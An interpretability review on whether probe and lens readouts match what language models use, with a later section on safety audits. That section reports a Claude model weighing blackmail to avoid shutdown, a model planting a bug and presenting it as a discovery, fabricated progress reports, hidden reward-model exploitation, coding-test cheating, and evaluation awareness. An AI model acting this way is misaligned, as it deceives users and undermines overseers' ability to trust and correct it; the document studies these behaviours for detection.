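Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found cases in one small vision transformer where information was readable and used, readable but not used, used but not readable, and neither. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a residual stream for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, has its own stream, from which the model takes its answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count black shapes on a grid, from 1 to 10, until it counted every test image correctly. They then trained linear probes to read the count from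 a single token, and used activation patching to test whether the answer depended on that token.

In a patching experiment, Huang and Chang ran a model on two images, one containing objects A and B and the other only A. They copied the activation at A from the two-object run into the one-object run. Object A looks the same in both images, so the copy should change the answer only if that activation also holds information about the rest of the image. In the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens there. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations no longer changed the answer.

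| | Patching changes the answer | Patching does not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy above 90% | CLS token, final layers | Object tokens, final layers; CLS token, middle layers |
| Lower probe accuracy | Object tokens, middle layers | CLS token, early layers |

The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. The mismatches are less surprising given that an object token can affect the answer only if attention copies something from it to CLS. After the last attention step, the token's contents cannot affect the answer, even if they are easy to read. The same is true of earlier tokens in a language model's prompt.

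The middle-layer result depends partly on the probe's task, which was to pick the exact count from ten options, whereas the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. When the first image had three objects, copying one object's activation into a one-object run raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. These tokens seem to carry a rough count, which an easier probing task might have revealed.

The model may use the count in CLS in the middle layers despite the null result there. The object tokens still hold the original information, and later attention can write it to CLS again after the patch. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation, which they call preliminary.

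*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments that swap one concept for another inside Claude. The Jacobian lens reads each word along its own direction in the residual stream. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along each word's direction and exchanged the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken step of this kind, swapping produced the predicted answer 70% of the time, which shows that the model used concepts the lens could read.

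In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or check it for a change of language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted it.

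A model that continues a text in Spanish must be using the fact that the text is Spanish, but it doesn't depend on the copy of that fact the lens displays. The swap also covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage.

Line breaks are the opposite case. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of similar length, it broke its line in about the right place, so it must have tracked the length somehow. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

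Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on the question. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for which the logit lens gives almost the same list of words for "green". When researchers asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the model's answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second did not. When the question was about the code for green on web pages, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

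Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which of several similar-looking features would change an answer, in ten groups of three to five features. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking, and random guessing averages 0.5. With examples of text that activates each feature, the model scored 0.457. Adding the logit lens words improved the score only to 0.446, while adding the later features that each feature feeds into improved it to 0.381. The logit lens words gave almost no help within these groups, though the sample was small and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart.

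### Which parts of a probe's direction matter?

A probe reads along one direction, which may combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their prompts instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the layer 20 activations in terms of 16,384 features.

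They ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking uses $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. This value is large when the feature points along the probe's direction. The model ranking uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature would move the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

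Tiwari and colleagues compared "shared" features, which ranked near the top for both the probe and the model, with an equal number of "probe-only" features, which ranked high only for the probe. They ablated a feature by subtracting its contribution from the stream. Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer on about 12% of statements, while removing 16 probe-only features changed it on about 6%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones.

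They also trained a selection method that accounts for how active each feature is, so it picks the features that contribute most to the probe's score in practice. The table compares sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
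| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and the features that contributed most to the probe's score also had the largest effect on the model. Despite the paper's title, then, these results do not show that the probe detects something the model doesn't use. The mismatch arises when a researcher judges features only by how closely they align with the probe. It was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%.

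It is less clear what the shared features represent. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently support the answer "True", but this does not show that they represent whether the statement is true. Swapping their values between matched true and false statements, as Ahmad and colleagues did with single neurons, would test that more directly.

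*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the network's activations, but removing the probes' directions had little effect, or about as much as removing random ones. Removing a single direction is a limited test, though, because the network may also encode the same fact along other directions.

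### English and Latin-script words in the middle layers

When a model writes in another language, readouts of its middle layers often show English words. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 is asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answers 大 ("big"), and the Jacobian lens shows "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"), so the model relies on what the lens displays as "big".

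The lens has to label a direction with some token, and an English word may score highest on a concept that all languages share, so an English readout does not show that the model is working in English. *RomanLens* (2025) describes a patching design that separates concept from language. A model translates "sun" from French into Hindi, and the researcher replaces the residual stream at that word with the stream from prompts that translate "elephant" between other languages. If the patch begins early enough, the model outputs the Hindi word for "elephant". In that case, the stream at that word carries the concept but does not determine the output language.

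Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for the layer at which the output language becomes fixed. Their prompts end with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the residual stream at the colon from successful translations into failed ones. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying the state at around layer 16 from a translation into English made the model write mostly in English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the patch at that depth transferred the language but not the content. Content began to transfer at layer 17, while most switches to other target languages came at layers 22 to 24.

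Qian and Scherrer conclude that a default English signal comes first, but they took the English state from prompts that asked for English. Their experiment shows where that request takes effect and leaves open whether a model writing Chinese passes through English. They also tried to reproduce the switch with readable features, by changing sparse autoencoder features associated with each language. This left only 0 to 5% of outputs in English, compared with 76 to 97% when they copied the whole state, so the features did not capture the signal that the model clearly used.

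In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama and Aya models convert words from one script to another, such as from Malayalam script to Devanagari, which is used for Hindi. In the last ten layers, the logit lens often showed pieces of the word in Latin letters before the target script appeared. The researchers treat this as evidence about what can be decoded rather than about causes.

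Their interventions concern the choice of script. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same Hindi text in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and copied the outputs of five late attention heads from the Devanagari run into the Latin one. Doing this at every generated token made the model switch to Devanagari on all the test prompts. Copying the outputs of five random heads had no such effect. The five late heads evidently control the script, but that doesn't show that the model needs the Latin-letter word to write the Devanagari one. To find out, a researcher could swap the Latin-letter pieces of one word for those of another and check whether the Devanagari output changes to match, as it did for "big" and "long".

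### Patching in another value

An auditor who finds a concept in a middle layer can begin by replacing it with another and checking whether the model gives the answer that follows from the new concept. If the original concept was an early guess that later layers were going to replace anyway, changing it will not change the answer. Checking for a specific answer also rules out general damage, which might stop Sonnet 4.5 from giving its original answer, 8, but would be unlikely to make it give the predicted answer, 6.

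Patching can show that a model relies on a component even when deletion misses it. Gurgurov and colleagues made the model switch from Devanagari to Latin letters on 77% of prompts by copying in head outputs from Latin-letter runs. When they instead set the outputs of the ten strongest heads to zero, the model switched on only 20%. They infer that other pathways compensate for the deleted heads. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is that patching adds support for Latin script and deletion does not.

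A patch can succeed for the wrong reason if it changes more than the auditor intended. The direction for "spider" might point partly towards "8", so that swapping it would change the answer without any reasoning about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers at various depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

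Patching from an unrelated example is another useful control. On multiple-choice reading questions that Gemma 3 4B had answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another, Qian and Scherrer replaced the layer 17 state with the one from the correct run. Accuracy rose to 71%. When the state came from a different question, accuracy was 26%, about chance, so the patch must have carried information specific to the question.

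A patch can also fail to change the output even when the model uses the information. The middle-layer CLS token may be an example, because the object tokens could restore the count. Later components can offset a patch just as they offset an ablation. In the constructed example, if a patch makes component A write 0 logits instead of 2, component B responds exactly as it does when A is removed.

### Ablating a component together with its backups

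If other components compensate when one is removed, the experiment needs to remove those backups too. In the constructed example, B writes −0.7 times A's output in the erasure case, and 1.4 minus 0.7 times A's output in the backup case. The table shows the output in each experiment, with the change from the normal run in brackets. "Frozen" means that B keeps writing what it wrote in the normal run.

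| Experiment | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.6 | 2 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 (−0.6) | 1.4 (−0.6) |
| A removed, B frozen | −1.4 (−2) | 0 (−2) |
| B removed | 2 (+1.4) | 2 (0) |
| A and B removed | 0 (−0.6) | 0 (−2) |

In the backup case, removing both components causes a loss of 2 logits, which is how much the answer depended on A when nothing had been removed. In the erasure case, removing both causes a loss of 0.6 logits, the same as removing A alone, because B has nothing to cancel once A is gone.

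Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses does not distinguish backup from erasure. In the backup case, the sum is 0.6 and the joint loss is 1.4 higher. In the erasure case, removing B alone produces a gain of 1.4, so the sum is −0.8, and the joint loss is again 1.4 higher. An excess over the sum, such as the one Gong and colleagues found for GPT-2's name movers and their backups, therefore shows that the components interact but not how. The auditor also needs to measure the effect of removing B alone, which is zero for a dormant backup and a gain for an eraser.

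This test depends on an accurate list of backups. Conditional co-ablation can find backups for a component that the auditor has already identified, but a search over components may miss a copy of the information at another token position. Adding components to the list also makes the ablation more likely to destroy something unrelated.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example from BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text. A probe could read spatial information from one of its layers, but removing a single direction there had no clear effect. Removing 16 directions had an effect, but it wasn't specific to spatial information. The paper takes this to mean that the information is entangled with the model's general abilities. If so, a large drop in performance is weak evidence that the model relied on what the probe read.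 The drop needs to be compared with the effect of removing an equal number of random directions.

### Freezing later components

Holding B at its normal output keeps compensation and released erasure out of the measurement. In the table, the loss is then 2 logits in both cases, which is A's direct effect. The final normalisation must also stay fixed.

The result can exaggerate how much A contributes to the normal output. In the erasure case, the frozen B still writes its cancellation after A's signal is gone, which pushes the output down to −1.4. The intact model never produces that combination. The loss of 2 logits correctly measures what A wrote, but only 0.6 of those logits reached the intact model's output.

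Freezing everything after A also hides indirect use, such as a "Mars" signal that a later component turns into "red". Freezing one suspected route at a time and measuring how much of the effect disappears is more informative.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how unspoken concepts affect a model's answer. They represented each concept by the model's average activation on prompts that imply it, and split this vector into a part built from Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. Swapping only the remainder changed the answer to the predicted one on 28% of 90 prompts. When they repeated the swap with the concept's lens directions held at their normal values, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the directions that the lens reads. Without this second test, the first result would have suggested that the lens was missing something the model used.

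### Varying the size of the intervention

Any of these interventions can look ineffective on an activation plateau. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised the number to 101. An auditor who tried only the normal strength would have missed some cases in which the model used the concept.

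Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the activation before the swap, and number words did worst. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that the lens does not associate with number words. Increasing the strength of the swap can't distinguish these explanations.

A strong intervention does not always help either. Qian and Scherrer's language features failed to switch the output to English even at four times their normal strength. Very large interventions can also misrepresent what a component normally does. In the Qwen model that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one neuron normally lowers the correct verdict's lead by 5.7 logits (summed over the true and false statements), but it raised the lead by 8.7 when the earlier signal was pushed to extreme values. A sensible upper limit is the activation's value on a contrasting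 text.

If none of this changes the output, the model may still use the information elsewhere. Qian and Scherrer found that 50 sparse autoencoder features at layers 24 and 25 of Gemma 3 4B accounted for over 90% of the difference between the states for Norwegian and Swedish output, and likewise for Ukrainian and Russian. Yet copying the whole state at the last token changed the output language only 6 to 7% of the time, compared with up to 3% without a patch. They patched one token at one layer in each run, and they caution that other positions, or several layers together, may determine the output language.

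## How well intermediate readouts have served safety audits

Swapping or ablating a concept can show whether a model uses it, but the auditor first has to know which concept to test. Readouts have mostly helped with this choice by suggesting concepts that a model may represent but that don't appear in its output. The auditor then looks for other evidence, the quality of which varies greatly between published audits.

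### Did the model recognise a test?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to transcripts from Anthropic's alignment tests. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day. It also learns that the executive is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so the model may have recognised that the scenario was artificial.

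To test whether this affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark", and removed their lens directions from the residual stream at every token position. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, saying that blackmail is wrong.

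Nanda argues in a review of the paper that this result is confounded, because removing the directions also changes which words the model writes. A model that cannot easily write "this is a test" may behave differently for that reason alone, since each word it writes influences the next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the normal runs, even in the roughly 52 where it did not mention a test. If the 7% rate from the altered runs had applied to those 52, about four would have included an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. That supports Nanda's view, though the runs come from only six prompts. A cleaner test would remove the directions while the model reads the emails and leave them in place while it writes.

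Another ablation in the same paper has a better control. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted it to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and had to report on its progress. The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 ethics-related tokens raised the score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so on this test the ablation did not make models less honest in general. On a second test, which used role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, a similar ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Either ablation could still have worked by changing the words that the trained model wrote.

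In a third test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research, and an auditing agent returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in the field. At the invented results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text planted in its input. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading, and counts the case as strong support for using the lens to form hypotheses. The evidence comes only from reading the lens, and whether the recognition caused the model to leave the results out remains untested.

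The same is true of four transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. The words fit strikingly well, but the researchers already knew what the model did next, and they could look for a fitting word across many tokens and layers. An auditor who wants to monitor ordinary traffic also needs to know how often "fake" appears when nothing is wrong. Nanda suspects there would be many false alarms.

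### Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces a list of single tokens. A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Anthropic used in the Opus 4.6 audit, produces a few paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. A verbaliser, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a description, and a reconstructor, $R$, turns the description back into an activation. They train the two together to minimise

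$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2\big].$$

A description that lets $R$ rebuild the activation must carry much of the activation's information. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote. The finished autoencoders explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The best-checked finding from this tool concerns early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. On one prompt that led to a Russian answer, the tool described the user as a Russian speaker before the first obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response in the original language, and later found such examples. These examples strongly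 support the hypothesis because the training data is independent of any readout, but they are weaker evidence about the exact token at which the model first represented the user as a Russian speaker.

In another case, the auditors gave the model a calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph also showed an early answer ending in 91, which influenced the output more than the calculator's result did.

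The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. In a similar transcript, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result came back. Gurnee and colleagues trace this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so an auditor would have been wrong to take "hiding" as a sign of intent.

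Natural language autoencoders also invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such false claims are common, and further training did not make them rarer. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. These results come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but claims about what the model believes may have a different error rate.

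The researchers tested whether the tool detects evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by changing conditions that should make it more or less likely. They rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, and added or subtracted a residual-stream direction associated with being tested. The share of transcripts with signs of awareness generally moved as expected. That share was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the tool flagged two, both about designing evaluations. These results support comparing groups of transcripts, but they don't show that any single flag is correct.

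Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with these flags, which the autoencoder had assigned to 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts. They scored each position by the lens's support for "fictional" and "simulation", minus its average support for a hundred unrelated words. A random flagged position outscored a random unflagged one 85.3% of the time (an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance).

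Even this level of agreement would produce far more alarms than flags, because the flags are so rare. With an AUC of 0.85, a cut-off that catches 80% of the flagged positions might also catch about 25% of the others. The two tools would then agree on 158 of the alarms and disagree on more than 23,000.

### Models that researchers trained to misbehave

A model with a known hidden tendency, which researchers call a model organism, gives a clearer test. Gurnee and colleagues examined two, one of which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It was trained first on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Safety training by reinforcement learning then removed only some of the misbehaviour. The researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten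 tokens at the start of the answer. These words appeared often in this model and almost never in a version without the special training.

However, they were already common after the model had trained on the documents alone, before it had learned to cheat. The lens may therefore have detected that the model had read a lot about cheating. Comparing it with a model that had read the same documents and then learned not to cheat would help separate knowledge of cheating from intent to cheat. Nanda is also not very impressed by this result, because broad misalignment of this kind is probably easy to detect.

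The other model organism had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It exploited biases that it treated as common to these systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and hid that it was doing so. At the start of its answers, the Jacobian lens often showed "reward" and "bias", even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". The Jacobian lens showed neither word in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the misaligned model. Nanda finds this case much more impressive, because discovering the objective had previously taken teams of researchers considerable effort. He cautions that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic constantly, which may make a model organism easier to read than a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident.

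### Giving readouts to an auditing agent

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so Anthropic also tests whether AI agents can use these tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective of pleasing reward models. To succeed, Sonnet had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting the reward models' biases. Some runs used a natural language autoencoder and others used a sparse autoencoder. Researchers or other models have to label the directions a sparse autoencoder learns before anyone can read them.

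With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause without searching the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It revealed specific biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the general idea of pleasing reward models.

This success needs careful interpretation because the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented research paper from which that model had learned about the biases. When a description named the paper, the information could have come from the verbaliser's weights or from the activation. The description is useful either way to an auditor looking for anything the model knows, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represented at that moment.

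Gurnee and colleagues compared all three tools on a different task, in which an agent running on Opus 4.6 judged 18 claims about what the model represented in six transcripts. A language model scored each answer out of ten for correctness and evidence. On four claims, the agent did modestly better with the Jacobian lens than with a sparse autoencoder, and on one it did worse. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well with the lens as with the natural language autoencoder.

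The lens fell well short on the other two transcripts. On the one with the Russian answer, the agent scored 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the natural language autoencoder. The lens showed no specifically Russian words before "vodka". In the other transcript, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, a user asked for an odd one, and the model answered 42. The agent had to judge whether the model had registered that it was meeting a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. A list of words is poorly suited to showing how several ideas relate, and the agent considered the lens's "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" suggestive but inconclusive. It scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder.

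The comparison favours the natural language autoencoder, because the answers counted as correct came largely from the paper that introduced it. If the autoencoder had misread a transcript, a correct reading from the lens would have been marked wrong. The lens also read only one layer. The lens's results are encouraging for a tool that takes so little compute, but they measure agreement with another readout more than accuracy.

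### Detection tests with known answers

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a test that judges readouts against a label in the model's answer instead of against another readout. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. Whether § appears is the label for each prompt, and it depends strongly on what the model believes about its situation. On a set of harmful requests, § appeared in 5% of answers normally, in 94% when the system prompt described an evaluation, and in none when the system prompt ruled one out.

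The researchers tried linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a copy of the model further trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. They built all the tools on the original model so that none could learn what § means. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each tool for predicting the symbol from the activation just before the model starts to reason.

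| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (built to study evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (also built for this purpose) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable. The medians may be too high, because the researchers tried ten probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts and picked the highest-scoring one of each. The BBH results are also hard to interpret, because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

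Some of the apparent errors may come from flaws in the label. The symbol tends to appear on prompts where the original model remarks that the text looks like a test question (rank correlation 0.42). It is almost uncorrelated with remarks about the user's intentions, such as a suspicion that someone is checking whether the model will refuse (−0.09), so a tool that correctly detected such suspicion would score badly. The symbol also rarely appeared in tests where the model acts as an agent, even when the system prompt described an evaluation.

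One of the weak probes, with a median AUC of only 0.485, could still change the model's behaviour. Adding its direction to the stream raised the symbol's rate on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A direction can therefore control a model's behaviour without predicting that behaviour on a particular prompt, so an auditor who confirmed a probe only by steering would trust its readings too much.

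Readouts have done better at predicting wrong answers. *U-Space* uses Jacobian lens directions for words of doubt and certainty to estimate whether a model's answer is correct. Its score beat established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. But the score also includes the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities, so this success is not due to the lens alone.

### When two readouts disagree

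Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when models settle on an answer while writing out their reasoning. For nine models on seven sets of problems, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer at each step of the text, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. On average, this measure of commitment matched whether the text had already stated the answer on only 61.9% of steps. In most mismatches, the model seemed to have already settled but was still writing as if it were working the problem out.

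One check of the logit lens compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In almost all the remaining cases, only Patchscopes found the answer. The reverse happened on no steps at middle depth and on 1.5% at the final layer.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the logit lens is conservative and rarely shows an answer that isn't there. If Patchscopes is right, the lens misses the answer on about a quarter of steps. But in Patchscopes the model processes the inserted activation further before it replies, so it may work out an answer that the activation did not yet contain. The tuned lens has the same problem, so agreement between the tools doesn't show which of them is right.

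A test on the written text gives better support. Replacing the reasoning after the point where the model seemed to have settled changed its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. If the lens had often placed that point too early, the replacement should have produced more wrong answers.

Anthropic is similarly cautious. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the company's tools for turning activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although they already underlie monitors it runs in production. Demand for such tools is also growing. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

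### How many errors come from later layers?

A readout gives a false alarm when it shows a concept that later layers cancel or never use, and it misses a concept when the model uses it but the readout does not show it. None of these audits or detection tests measured what share of its errors came from correction by later layers.

A likely false alarm comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. Right after that option, the lens strongly showed "BUT". The model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases, though an auditor would have expected an objection. When the opening words contained a factual error instead, it nearly always corrected the error or stopped. Later layers may have erased the objection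 to the rejected option, the objection may have been too weak to affect them, or the model may have used "BUT" for something other than objecting.

The blackmail test produced an unusually clear miss. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, yet the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. The missing Russian words in the Jacobian lens may be another miss, if the autoencoder's descriptions of that transcript were correct. Correction by later layers does not readily explain either case, because a concept should still be readable before later layers erase it.

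The tools should also differ in which error they make more often. A natural language autoencoder is trained to rebuild the whole activation, which encourages it to describe leftover information that later layers ignore. The Jacobian lens should filter out some of it, but can also miss concepts whose effects vary between contexts. To compare the tools directly, researchers would need texts for which they know both what the activation contains and what the model uses.

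Some errors, such as the invented Korean chronicle, have nothing to do with the layers that follow. Others come from the Jacobian lens. Anthropic revised it in October 2026 after finding that very noisy gradients at some token positions were corrupting the average. The new version, the J++ lens, mostly discards those positions and filters out spurious words. It finds intermediate steps more reliably, so part of the original lens's error came from how researchers had built it.

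The disagreement between Patchscopes and the logit lens also probably comes mostly from the methods themselves, rather than from correction by later layers. The two methods disagreed about as often at the final layer as at middle depth, even though the logit lens gives the model's actual output at the final layer and no layers remain to correct anything.

The best hint that later layers play a role comes from the model that behaved in ways reward models score highly. Text from a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models and their biases. Text from one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not, though it often mentioned particular biases. Later layers may have erased the general idea after using it to select a bias, or changed it into a form that the second autoencoder could not translate. Tracking the signal through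 the layers in between, as Janiak and colleagues did for a head in GELU-4L, could distinguish these explanations.

Most of the detection scores cannot show whether later layers erased a signal, because they combine many layers. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, average each lens readout over layers 24 to 58, so a signal that is strong at layer 30 and gone by layer 50 can get the same score as a weak signal that lasts through all of those layers. Scoring each layer separately, on prompts where the model did and did not print §, would show whether the signals behind false alarms tend to start strong and then fade.
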